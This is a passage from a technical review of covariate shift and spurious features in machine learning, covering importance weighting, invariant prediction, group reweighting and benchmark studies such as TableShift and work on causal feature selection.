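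Strict overlap also implies that no classifier can tell the two groups apart with an accuracy above 1 − η. A researcher who estimates weights with a classifier can therefore use its accuracy to detect poor overlap. If the classifier separates training from test inputs with 95% accuracy, some weights must be at least 19 or at most 1/19. Researchers often discard the extreme inputs, but this can remove much of the data. At 95% accuracy, at most half of the pooled inputs can have an e(x) between 0.1 and 0.9, and at 99% accuracy at most a tenth can.

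The bound is much looser, however, if the features are strongly correlated. Overlap in a few features is also enough if the others give no further information about which group an input came from. For example, the photographs of cows and camels could have a million pixels, and the weights would still be 0.53 and 10 if the two distributions differed only in how often each shape appears with each background. A researcher would have to know or assume that this is the only difference. Weighting can also work well without strict overlap, as it does for the two almost identical normal distributions in the earlier example.

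*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) says that test inputs not covered by the training data are typical of many modern problems with high-dimensional inputs. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the work on weighting assumes that the density ratio has an upper limit or is known exactly.

Meeting one of the two conditions for weighting can also make the other harder to meet. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that measuring more features makes it more plausible that a study has accounted for every relevant difference between groups, but makes overlap less plausible. Zadrozny's advice to include every variable that affects selection has the same drawback. If the background is the only input, overlap is perfect and all the weights are 1, because sand is equally common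 in training and test. But the chance that an animal on sand is a camel falls from 95% in training to 50% in test. Adding the shape as an input makes P(y|x) stable, but it raises the largest weight to 10, or makes overlap fail if no cow in the training data stands on sand.

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* contains a similar warning about models that compress their inputs. In its example, the label depends on one feature, but the model keeps only another, which is unrelated to the label. Covariate shift and overlap both hold for the full input, but more data would not reduce the error.

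### Why the theory left features out

Zadrozny and Shimodaira gave part of the explanation in print. Zadrozny concentrated on selection that depends on x alone because, she wrote, econometricians want parameters that reflect the true dependence of y on x, while people who build classifiers mostly care about predictive performance and not the mechanisms behind the data. Shimodaira gave a mathematical reason in comments in the 2009 book. The simple structure of covariate shift allowed a clear solution, while selection bias without a specific structure is a difficult problem.

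Selection on x alone leaves P(y|x) unchanged, so a feature that adds no information about y beyond the other inputs in the population adds none in the selected sample either. In a correct model, this rules out the spurious significance that Heckman described, such as children appearing to affect wages. In the sharp photographs, the background adds nothing once the shape is known. In the blurred ones, it adds a great deal in training but nothing in the test set, which cannot happen under selection on x alone.

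The other reasons are inferences from how researchers set up the problem. They took the inputs as given. Storkey explained that a model of P(y|x) need not describe x because the values of x are always known. The inputs in early experiments were often short lists of variables, such as the 7 to 21 in the tests of KLIEP, and someone had usually decided in advance that each variable was worth including. A network that receives pixels forms its own features, so the question of which ones it uses is much more pressing.

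Researchers also worked with a single test distribution, from which they had a sample of inputs. If the background matched the animal in 95% of the blurred test photographs too, the background rule would be the best one, with an error of 5% against 20% for the shape rule. Relying on the background is a fault only when we consider other distributions that might arise. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore judge a model by its error on the worst of a set of possible distributions, and they call a feature spurious if the best model by this measure ignores it.

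Finally, researchers measured success by average loss, which can hide a complete failure on rare cases. If the background matched the animal in 90% of sharp test photographs, the background rule would misclassify only 10% of them, but its errors would include every cow on sand. Work on Waterbirds therefore reports accuracy separately for the rare combinations of bird and background.

### What the theory promised

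These researchers did not claim to have solved the problem of spurious features. Shimodaira and Zadrozny presented covariate shift as a special case of a larger problem. In the comments in the 2009 book, Storkey wrote that the problem of dataset shift is knowing precisely which shifts are possible, and that without some such knowledge the training data are useless in the new environment. The editors printed Ben-David's objection a page later.

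A different method could not have done better with the same information. Because no labelled photograph shows a cow on sand, the shape rule and the background rule fit the labelled photographs and the unlabelled test photographs equally well. Methods that constrain which features a model uses need more information, such as several training sets in which the association between background and label varies.

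Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied an example almost identical to the sharp photographs. Every linear classifier that gives more weight to the shape than to the background makes no errors in any training set, so adding more training sets of the same kind does not single out the classifier that ignores the background. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee success in linear classification if the reliable features can take values in use that they never took in training. Linear regression allows such a guarantee because enough data determine the equation of a line, which also applies outside the range of the data. In classification, many different boundaries can separate the same two groups of training examples, and an input outside both groups may be classified differently depending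 on the boundary.

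## Which researchers did ask about features?

Some researchers did ask which inputs a model should use, although the theory of covariate shift took them as given. Three chapters of the 2009 book on dataset shift address the question, and specialists in causality and neural networks later studied it in much more depth. Most of their methods need information that a correction for covariate shift does not, such as data from several environments, knowledge of causes, or which feature to distrust.

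### Emeralds, pixels and pivots

The philosopher David Corfield's chapter treats dataset shift as a case of the problem of induction, the question of when a pattern in observed cases will hold in new ones. Corfield uses a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Goodman defined an object as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore supports two predictions about the first emerald examined afterwards, that it will be green and that it will be blue.

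Goodman answered that people have long used "green" in successful predictions and have never used "grue". Corfield adds that mineralogy and optics give no reason for a stone's colour to depend on when somebody first sees it. In both accounts, the knowledge that rules out "grue" comes from outside the sample, as it does when people identify an animal by its shape rather than its background.

Corfield applies this to the choice of inputs. Suppose the top left pixel of a handwritten digit is dark in 80% of training images and 20% of test images. A researcher who knows the pixel is irrelevant can drop it, which removes the shift. A mapping of the inputs should match the two distributions, but the images it merges should also have similar labels. Mapping every image to the same point would meet only the first requirement.

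Corfield argues that people judge relevance from what they know about kinds of things and their causes. A traveller who sees an unfamiliar animal suckling its young can infer much about its anatomy. If the first 20 animals of the species all have a bald patch, the traveller will suspect a skin disease before concluding that the whole species has bald patches. Corfield also suggests that a classifier based on the causes of the label should keep working when the distribution of the other variables changes. The chapter gives no algorithm for finding those causes, but six years later statisticians developed one based on the same idea.

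One method that Corfield cites turned background knowledge into an algorithm. In 2006 John Blitzer, Ryan McDonald and Fernando Pereira wanted to label the parts of speech in medical articles, using labelled text from the Wall Street Journal and unlabelled medical text. Many medical words never occur in the newspaper, so overlap fails for them. The method starts from pivot features, which are common and behave alike in both kinds of text. For example, a word between "a" and "required by" is probably a noun in either.

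For each pivot, the method fits a linear model that uses the other features to predict whether the pivot is present. This requires no part-of-speech labels, because pivots can be identified in unlabeled text. A financial noun and a medical noun that predict the same pivots get similar values in a new, smaller set of features. A model trained on those features in newspaper text can then label medical words that didn't appear in the newspaper. The researcher has to supply the pivots, or a rule for choosing them, and the pivots must behave the same way in both sources.

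### An adversary that deletes features

In another chapter, Amir Globerson and colleagues train a classifier to survive the loss of its most useful features. They modify the support vector machine, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and predicts a label of 1 or −1 from the sign of this score. If w is the list of coefficients, they minimise over w

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max over αᵢ of [1 − yᵢ w · (xᵢ ∘ (1 − αᵢ))]₊

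The list αᵢ has a 1 for each of the K features that an imaginary adversary deletes from example i and a 0 for the others. The symbol ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The bracket with the plus sign is the hinge loss, which is zero if the score is on the correct side by at least 1 and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The first term discourages large coefficients, and C sets the balance between that term and the hinge loss.

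The adversary does the most damage by deleting the K features that contribute most to the correct answer. Suppose a spam email contains five suspicious words and K is 2. If the filter gives one word a coefficient of 2 and ignores the rest, deleting that word cuts the score from 2 to 0 and raises the loss to 1. If each word has a coefficient of 0.4, deleting two words cuts the score only from 2 to 1.2, and the loss stays at zero. The objective therefore favours classifiers that spread weight over many features.

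For their largest test, Globerson and colleagues trained on 4,000 emails from one inbox and tested on 7,500 emails from three others, with a vocabulary of about 207,000 words. An ordinary support vector machine classified 77.2% of the test emails correctly, and the new version, with K = 14, classified 86.6%, which is a large gain, though on a single dataset. Nobody had deleted words from the test emails, so the method helped with a real difference between inboxes. Training requires a value for K, which they chose on separate tuning data, but no inputs from the test distribution.

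The adversary does not distinguish reliable features from spurious ones. If the only two features are an animal's shape and its background, and the adversary can delete one of them (K = 1), the best classifier gives them equal coefficients and cannot classify a cow on sand. The method protects against features that disappear, but a spurious feature usually remains and predicts the wrong label.

### Features with matching distributions

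Shai Ben-David's chapter gives an upper limit on the test error of any classifier h in a family of candidates:

test error of h ≤ training error of h + divergence + joint error

The divergence is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on test inputs. Researchers can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, provided the family is not too rich. The joint error is the lowest total of training error and test error that any one classifier in the family achieves, and estimating it requires test labels.

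Let h* be the classifier with the lowest total. On a test case, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on test inputs exceeds their rate on training inputs by at most the divergence. On a training case, they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these bounds gives the three terms, which completes the proof.

The limit holds whether or not P(y|x) changes, and it suggested a way to choose features. Many researchers trained neural networks to turn inputs into a representation, a set of internal features, whose distribution is the same in training and test. In one popular design, they train a second network to distinguish training inputs from test inputs by their representations, and train the first network to make the second fail. This reduces the divergence, while training on labelled examples reduces the training error.

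Meanwhile, the joint error can rise unnoticed. In the blurred photographs of cows and camels, the background alone and the shape alone each have the same distribution in training and test. A method that considers only the first two terms selects the background because its training error is 5%, against 20% for the shape. But the background's joint error is 55%, against 40% for the shape.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed an example in which matching the distributions causes the failure. Training inputs lie between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −½. Test inputs lie between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 1½. A classifier that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no errors on either set. Adding 1 to every training input and subtracting 1 from every test input makes both sets fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly,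 but label 1 then belongs to the upper half in training and the lower half in the test set. Any classifier that uses these shifted inputs is wrong about each point in exactly one of the two sets, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

The original inputs satisfied the covariate shift assumption because no point belonged to both sets, but the transformed inputs did not. Ben-David had already remarked that a learner who uses such a representation gives up the assumption to get similar distributions.

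Matching also fails when labels are more common in one set than in the other. Suppose half of the training cases and 90% of the test cases are positive. If the representations have identical distributions, any classifier that uses them predicts "positive" equally often in both sets, so its two error rates must add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues proved a general limit that also covers imperfect matching:

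training error + test error ≥ ½ (D_label − D_representation)²

Each D measures the distance between the training and test distributions as the square root of their Jensen–Shannon divergence. In this example the formula guarantees a total of only 7%, so it can be much weaker than the simple count.

They also trained an adversarial network on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits whose digit frequencies differ. Accuracy on the test collection rose quickly in the first ten iterations and then gradually declined, although training accuracy kept improving. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ, and aims instead to match the distribution of features within each label.

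### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Covariate shift was also the starting point for influential work on causality. Bernhard Schölkopf recalls in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) that his group began with the intuition that causal mechanisms should stay the same when their inputs change. They then noticed that many classifiers instead predict a cause from its effects.

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, assume that the distribution of a cause contains no information about the mechanism that produces the effect. Like Storkey, they conclude that covariate shift is the natural assumption if x causes y but not if y causes x. In handwriting recognition, for example, the label y is the cause, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image.

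They also predicted when semi-supervised learning, in which a learner receives extra unlabelled inputs from the same distribution as the training data, would help. The extra inputs improve the estimate of P(x), which should not help in estimating P(y|x) if x causes y, but may help if y causes x.

To test this, they sorted datasets from earlier experiments by causal direction and compared the published results. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven regression datasets where the label caused some of the inputs (p = 0.016, the smallest value their test can give with seven datasets). In nine datasets where the inputs caused the label, there was usually little improvement (p = 0.65). The classification results showed the same pattern, but the inputs caused the label in very few of those datasets, one out of eight in one collection and three out of 26 in another.

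The sorting was subjective, although for regression the researchers finished it before the analysis. The results are also only indirect evidence about shift, because none of the experiments involved a changed distribution. *Causality for Machine Learning* and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) repeat the main conclusion, that P(y|x) should be stable only when the inputs are causes.

A researcher who knows the causal direction can judge whether covariate shift is plausible, but this theory treats all the inputs as a single variable, so it isn't enough for choosing among them.

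### Testing sets of features across environments

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, took that step with data from several environments, such as laboratory conditions, hospitals or regions. They assume that some set S of the inputs predicts the label in the same way everywhere:

y = γ · x + ε

The coefficients γ are zero outside S. The error ε has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the inputs in S. The direct causes of y form such a set if no environment interferes with y itself and no hidden variable affects both y and its causes. Nobody has to know what differs between the environments.

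For every possible set of inputs, the method fits a regression and checks whether the relationship with y is the same in all environments. It returns only the inputs that belong to every set that passes. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid set, the set of true causes passes with probability at least 95%. When it passes, every input the method returns is a true cause.

This caution can lead the method to return no inputs. If the environments are identical, every set passes the test, including the empty set, so no input belongs to all of them. The same can happen when the environments differ. Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of one collection of blurred photographs and 80% of another. The shape passes and the background fails, but the empty set also passes because cows and camels are equally common in both collections.

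Peters and colleagues simulated 100 kinds of causal system, 1,000 times each. Their method identified a false cause in no more than 5% of runs, whereas every competing method did so in at least 40% of runs under some conditions. Their method was best at finding the exact set of causes in 23 of the 100 settings, while LiNGAM, a competing method, was best in 54.

They also applied it to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, using 160 normal samples and 1,479 strains each missing one gene. They used the method to predict eight gene pairs in which the first gene affects the second. They checked each prediction against the strain missing the first gene, after keeping that strain out of the analysis, and six of the eight were correct. Random guesses would be correct 9% of the time, and other methods got one or two of their top eight pairs right. With different technical settings, the share of correct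 pairs ranged from 43% to 100%, but the 100% came from a single pair.

The number of possible sets of inputs doubles with every added input. Peters and colleagues could test all 8,192 sets in a study of 4,739 American school pupils with 13 attributes, but nobody could test every set of pixels in a photograph. A single pixel is also rarely a cause of anything, so with images a method has to construct stable features as well as select them.

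### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) extended the idea to neural networks. A network Φ turns the input into a representation, and a final classifier w turns the representation into a prediction. Training should find a representation for which the same w is the best classifier in every environment.

On the coloured digits, a classifier that relies on colour should be 80% confident in one training set and 90% confident in the other, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. A classifier that relies on the digit's shape should be 75% confident in each.

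Finding the best w for every candidate representation would be very slow. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w as the number 1 and minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + c × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

R_e is the average loss in environment e, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero when scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would not reduce the loss. On the coloured digits, a model trained the ordinary way classified only 17% of test images correctly, because the colours were mostly reversed in the test set. A model trained with IRMv1 classified 67% correctly, where the best possible was 75%.

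Later work found serious weaknesses in invariant risk minimization. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that in a linear model the method can fail unless there are more training environments than dimensions of spurious features. With a nonlinear model, a solution can satisfy the penalty almost perfectly and still behave like an ordinary model in environments unlike the training ones, which are the environments the method was meant to handle.

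*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) finds that IRMv1, the simplified penalty, can accept representations that the original definition would reject, even with unlimited data. In experiments with the coloured digits, this failure was clearest when colour was the stable feature and the digit was the unstable one.

The penalty also has a trivial solution. If the network always outputs zero, scaling its output changes nothing and the slope is zero. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares training methods on two versions of the coloured digits. One version of IRMv1 had a training and test loss of 0.69 on both, the same as a classifier that gives every image a 50% chance of either label. A different way of enforcing the same constraint avoided the trivial solution. On the second version of the digits, it reached a test loss of 0.47, compared with 0.73 for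 ordinary training and 0.24 for a model that used only the stable feature.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares invariant risk minimization with ordinary training under different kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, both approach the same solution as the amount of data grows, and neither is clearly better with limited data. When the training data contain a confounder or features caused by the label, ordinary training stays biased no matter how much data there is, while invariant risk minimization can come close to the right answer. The extra environments are therefore most useful where the covariate shift assumption fails.

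### Weighting groups instead of inputs

If a researcher already knows which feature is spurious, a single training set can be enough. The researcher records the value a of that feature for each training example and divides the examples into groups by label and a, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, study weights that give every group equal influence:

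weight = 1 / (share of training examples in the group)

They cite Shimodaira as a source of this approach, but their weights depend on the label as well as the input. Weighting the blurred photographs by density ratio made the background look like the better feature, but group weights give the correct test errors of 50% for the background and 20% for the shape. They assume that photographs within each group look the same in training and test. In this example, that is a weaker condition than requiring P(y|x) to stay constant. Someone must label the cue in every training example, though not once the model is in use, and each further yes-or-no cue doubles the number of groups.

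In 2022 Maggie Makar and colleagues combined weights of this kind with matched representations. Their method first weights the training examples so that the label and the named cue are unrelated. It then penalises any difference between the representations of examples with one value of the cue and those with the other. Without the weighting, the two sets of examples would have different label frequencies, and matching them would run into the problem that Zhao and colleagues identified. Makar and colleagues found that the penalty improved predictions under shift, and that it could also make better use of limited data when there was no shift.

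### Why larger networks did worse

Sagawa and colleagues tested group weights on two image datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the label was whether the person had blond hair, and the spurious feature was gender. For each model they measured the worst-group error, which is the highest error rate of any group.

Making the models larger reduced the average error and raised the worst-group error. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The widest networks fitted every training example but misclassified over 60% of test images in the worst group, blond men. On Waterbirds, the best model used 90 random features and had a worst-group error of 26.6%. Models large enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

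Byrd and Lipton's finding that the effect of importance weights fades explains why the weights stopped helping, but not why the networks preferred the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues' proposed explanation for that preference is that large models tend towards the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples.

Sagawa and colleagues illustrated this with 3,000 artificial training points, in which the spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time. A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise the other 300 points. The reliable features were noisier, and even the best combination of them gives the wrong label about 16% of the time, so a model that relies on them has to memorise more points, about 480. The largest models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small one. When the researchers made the groups equal in size, relying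 on the spurious feature would have meant memorising half of the data, and larger models then did better in the worst group too.

They also proved a version of this for linear classifiers with many extra noise features. If the minority groups are rare enough and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the reliable one, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. Under similar conditions, a weighted classifier without the noise features has a worst-group error below one quarter.

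Discarding data worked better than weighting it. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the images in CelebA and 4.6% of those in Waterbirds. A large network trained on the remaining CelebA images had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small weighted network's 11.3%. Removing examples, unlike weighting them, changes how many a model must memorise for each solution.

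A model that stops using a spurious feature can become less accurate on test data from the training distribution. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, on such data, there is a trade-off between test loss and the model's reliance on the feature.

### Retraining the last layer

Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson found in 2022 that much of a network may need no correction. They trained networks in the ordinary way and then refitted only the last layer, which combines the network's internal features into a prediction. They refitted it on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. *A²* (2026), which uses the method as a benchmark, says the resulting classifier performs well despite spurious correlations. This success suggests that ordinary training had already produced useful features for the reliable cue,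 and that the main problem was that it gave them too little influence.

The approach needs group labels only for the held-out set, and labelling that set takes much less work than labelling all the training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) examines why the approach works so well. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) concerns a closely related step, fitting a linear classifier to a network's features. Whitening transforms those features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

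Other methods try to do without group labels. One, called JTT in *A²*, trains a first model normally, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first found difficult. This works if those examples mostly come from the groups in which the spurious feature misleads, but mislabelled examples are difficult too, so they also get extra weight. Another method, Roboshot, gives a language model a description of the task and asks it to describe the helpful and spurious features. It then adjusts the representation of each image to strengthen the helpful features and suppress the spurious ones. The researcher doesn't have to name a spurious cue, such as the background, because the language model identifies it. The method in *A²* instead changes the input so that the spurious feature does not enter the representation.

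## How often do real shifts fit the covariate shift assumption?

In data about people and traffic, changes in P(y|x) seem to do more damage than changes in P(x) alone. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised August 2025) examined 172 pairs of training and test distributions from eight tabular datasets. Changes in P(y|x) were the most common type of shift, although machine learning researchers have focused heavily on covariate shift. Methods designed to withstand shift did no better than ordinary training.

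Real shifts usually change P(x) and P(y|x) together, so researchers have measured how much of a model's lost accuracy comes from each.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, devised the method that most of this evidence relies on. Let R_tr(x) be a model's expected loss on training cases with input x, and R_te(x) its expected loss on test cases with the same input. If P(y|x) has not changed, the two are equal. They can only be compared at inputs that occur in both distributions, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution that favours inputs common in both:

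s(x) ∝ p_tr(x) p_te(x) / (p_tr(x) + p_te(x))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The increase in average loss is then the sum of three parts:

E_te[R_te(x)] − E_tr[R_tr(x)]

= E_s[R_tr(x)] − E_tr[R_tr(x)] (P(x) changes from training to shared)

+ E_s[R_te(x) − R_tr(x)] (P(y|x) changes)

+ E_te[R_te(x)] − E_s[R_te(x)] (P(x) changes from shared to test)

The diagnostic model in the earlier examples is wrong for 5% of patients under 60 and 20% of older ones, and the share under 60 falls from 80% to 30% at a new hospital. Suppose the two error rates also rise, to 10% and 30%. The overall error then rises from 8% to 24%. In the shared distribution, 58% of patients are under 60. The three parts of the increase are 3.2, 7.1 and 5.7 percentage points. The second part comes from the change in P(y|x) and accounts for 44% of the increase.

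That percentage depends on the choice of shared distribution. It would be 38% with the training hospital's mix of ages and 53% with the new hospital's. Cai and colleagues tried several definitions and found that the choice did not affect their practical conclusions much. The split also describes the effect on one model, so if P(y|x) changes without changing that model's loss, the middle part is zero.

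To estimate the parts, a researcher trains a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, as in one method for estimating importance weights. With equal numbers of both, each training example gets a weight proportional to the classifier's estimated probability that it came from the test set. A probability cannot exceed 1, so these weights avoid the extreme values that make importance weighting unstable.

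Cai and colleagues tried the method on US census data, where the task was to predict whether a person had a job. They knew the cause of each shift and checked whether the split pointed to a suitable remedy.

| Shift | Main source of the drop | Remedy | Test accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From West Virginia to Maryland, with education missing from the inputs | P(y\|x) | add education as an input | 61%, 70% |
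| From people aged 25 or under to all ages | P(x), at inputs rare or absent in training | collect data on all ages | 66%, 73% |
| From a sample with too many people aged 25 or under to all ages | P(x) | weight the existing data | 69%, 80% |

People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment. Leaving education out therefore made P(y|x) differ between the states, and adding it raised accuracy in Maryland without any new training cases from there. Importance weighting worked well in the last row, where the sample was biased but included every age.

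The method can also split the loss in accuracy using a network's internal features instead of its inputs. Cai and colleagues did this on satellite images for a network trained adversarially to make those features look alike in the training and test data. Compared with an ordinary network, it lost less accuracy to changes in the distribution of the features but more to changes in the relationship between features and labels. It did no better overall, a failure Zhao and colleagues had warned of.

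### Census records, taxis and traffic accidents

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the earlier version of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, applied this split to five tabular datasets and tested 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations. For each shift, the table shows how much accuracy the baseline, a set of decision trees, lost and how much of that loss came from changes in P(y|x). The last column shows how well a configuration's accuracy on the training distribution predicted its accuracy on the test distribution, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

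| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from P(y\|x) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
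| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last shift is artificial. Liu and colleagues created it because changes in P(y|x) dominated almost all the natural shifts they found. They also picked the table's test locations to show a wide range of changes in P(y|x), so the table is not a random sample.

Their broader count covers 169 pairs of training and test distributions. According to the detailed results, changes in P(y|x) caused over half of the fall in accuracy in 87% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. The introduction gives 80%. If the threshold is 60% of the fall instead of half, the figure drops to 70%, so many pairs were only just above the original threshold. The pairs also come from only seven settings, each with a single training source such as California, so they are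 not 169 independent tests. The evidence that P(y|x) often changes between places is strong, but none of these percentages is a reliable estimate of the rate for tabular data in general.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features are the main cause of changes in P(y|x). Census records, for example, omit local economic and political conditions that affect incomes. They expect P(y|x) to be more stable for images and text, because pixels and words usually contain most of what a person needs to choose the label. The type of shift also matters. On five common benchmarks divided by sex and race, a model trained on the largest group performed nearly as well on the smallest group as the best model for that group did, which suggests that P(y|x) differed little between the two groups.

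These results affect how researchers should compare methods. The models that did best on the training distribution also tended to do best on the test distribution when changes in P(x) caused most of the performance drop, but the ranking of models varied from shift to shift when changes in P(y|x) caused most of it. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues found the largest changes in P(y|x) among college-educated people in business and education jobs. They propose collecting new labels from groups like this instead of sampling the whole population evenly.

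### TableShift

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 prediction tasks from health, finance, education and public policy. Each task divides naturally into familiar and new domains, such as regions, schools or types of insurance. They included only tasks on which a well-tuned model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, so TableShift provides examples of harmful shifts but can't be used to estimate how common they are. The losses ranged from 1.3 percentage points, for predicting income in a new region, to 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at a new school would answer a question correctly.

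None of the 19 methods consistently beat standard decision-tree methods. Some methods designed for shift had a smaller performance gap between familiar and new domains, mainly because they did worse in the familiar ones.

Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy fell more where the frequency of the labels had changed more (a correlation of about 0.7). They found no clear relationship with their measures of change in P(x) or P(y|x). A pure covariate shift can also change P(y), as when the smoking ban changed the rate of lung cancer, so these results do not show that the shifts were label shifts in the strict sense, with P(x|y) fixed. One TableShift task, predicting whether borrowers repay home equity loans, divides the borrowers by an outside estimate of their credit risk. Riskier borrowers default more often, so P(y) changes, but if that estimate were among the inputs, the change could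 be a covariate shift without overlap.

Gardner and colleagues also report an exploratory finding that a model's predictions changed most where P(x) changed most, and suggest that covariate shift may explain much of the remaining loss. The inference is weak because a fixed model's predictions depend only on the inputs, so they would change with P(x) whether or not P(y|x) stayed the same. The split by Cai and colleagues is better evidence because it uses the test labels.

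In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer large models, which learn from many tables in advance and then receive a new task's labelled examples as part of their input. On three TableShift tasks, performance still generally fell in the new domain. The models that did best in the familiar domain tended to do best in the new one, as Gardner and colleagues had found. The loan task was a partial exception, because two models with middling scores in the familiar domain had the highest scores in the new one.

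Loza and colleagues report drops of 0.003 to 0.060 in the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the loan task, the best standard model in TableShift lost 22.6 points of accuracy. The two measures are not directly comparable, but unlike accuracy, the ranking probability does not depend on how common each label is. Some of the accuracy loss in TableShift may therefore come from a change in label frequency rather than a worse ability to tell cases apart.

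### Do causal features work better in new domains?

If P(y|x) often changes, a natural response is to keep only the features whose relationship with the label should be stable, usually taken to be the label's causes. Invariant prediction is based on this idea. Nastl and Hardt tested the idea in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using 16 tabular tasks, 14 of them from TableShift.

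Nastl and Hardt used published research and expert advice to sort the features of each task. "Causal" features almost certainly affect the label, and the label is unlikely to affect them. "Arguably causal" features include these and others that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may also affect them. In the diabetes task, they classed education and past smoking as causal. They classed obesity as only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also increase weight, and high blood pressure as anti-causal, meaning an effect of the disease. They then trained a range of models on each set of features and tested them in new domains.

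In all 16 tasks, models using every feature were the most accurate in both familiar and new domains, within the margin of error. Models using the arguably causal features came next, and those using only the strictly causal ones were the least accurate. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common label every time. Even the drop in accuracy between domains was significantly smaller with all features than with causal ones in seven tasks. Causal features had a smaller drop only for hospital deaths, where the model predicted the more common outcome every time.

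In the five tasks with features that were effects of the label, adding them to the causal or arguably causal features also improved accuracy in new domains, although using them alone sometimes worked extremely badly there. Invariant risk minimization and four related methods never beat ordinary training on the arguably causal features in the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could apply them.

Mistakes in classifying the features could have affected the results, so Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost none beat the full set. The exceptions were in the task about pupils' answers, where the better subsets all left out the skill that the question tested. That skill is almost certainly a cause of whether a pupil answers correctly, so these exceptions do not support selecting only causal features.

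For tables like these, the results are strong evidence against dropping features merely because they are not causal. A non-causal feature can stand in for an unrecorded cause. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) develops this explanation. Suppose an unrecorded factor, such as a state's economic policy, affects both household income and whether a family receives food stamps. When the factor differs between states, P(x), P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x) can all change. Including other features that carry information about the factor then makes the relationship between inputs and label more stable, even if those features have no effect on the label.

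Reddy and colleagues report signs of all four changes in eight TableShift datasets, but their figures for P(y|x) are unreliable. Seven of the eight are close to 2, although the quantity they estimate cannot exceed 1 bit for a label with two values. Their comparison of feature sets is more informative. Decision trees averaged 69.9% accuracy in new domains with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. A simple neural network reached 73.8% with the arguably causal features and 73.3% with all of them. Most of the gain from adding features therefore comes from relaxing a very strict definition of "causal".

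Nastl and Hardt suggest instead that the domains may be reweighted versions of one another, in which case the best predictor in one is also the best in the others. When the weights depend only on the inputs, this is covariate shift with overlap, and there is no reason to drop features from a model that is close to optimal on all of them. Liu and colleagues' results make this explanation unlikely for shifts between states, but it may fit some of the other tasks.

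### What defenders of causal selection answer

In the theory behind causal selection, a model based on all the direct causes has the lowest possible worst-case error if the other variables can change by any amount and the mechanism that produces the label stays the same. Nastl and Hardt accept this result, and their own simulations confirm that causal features perform better only after a strong shift. But they doubt that these conditions are realistic for the data they studied.

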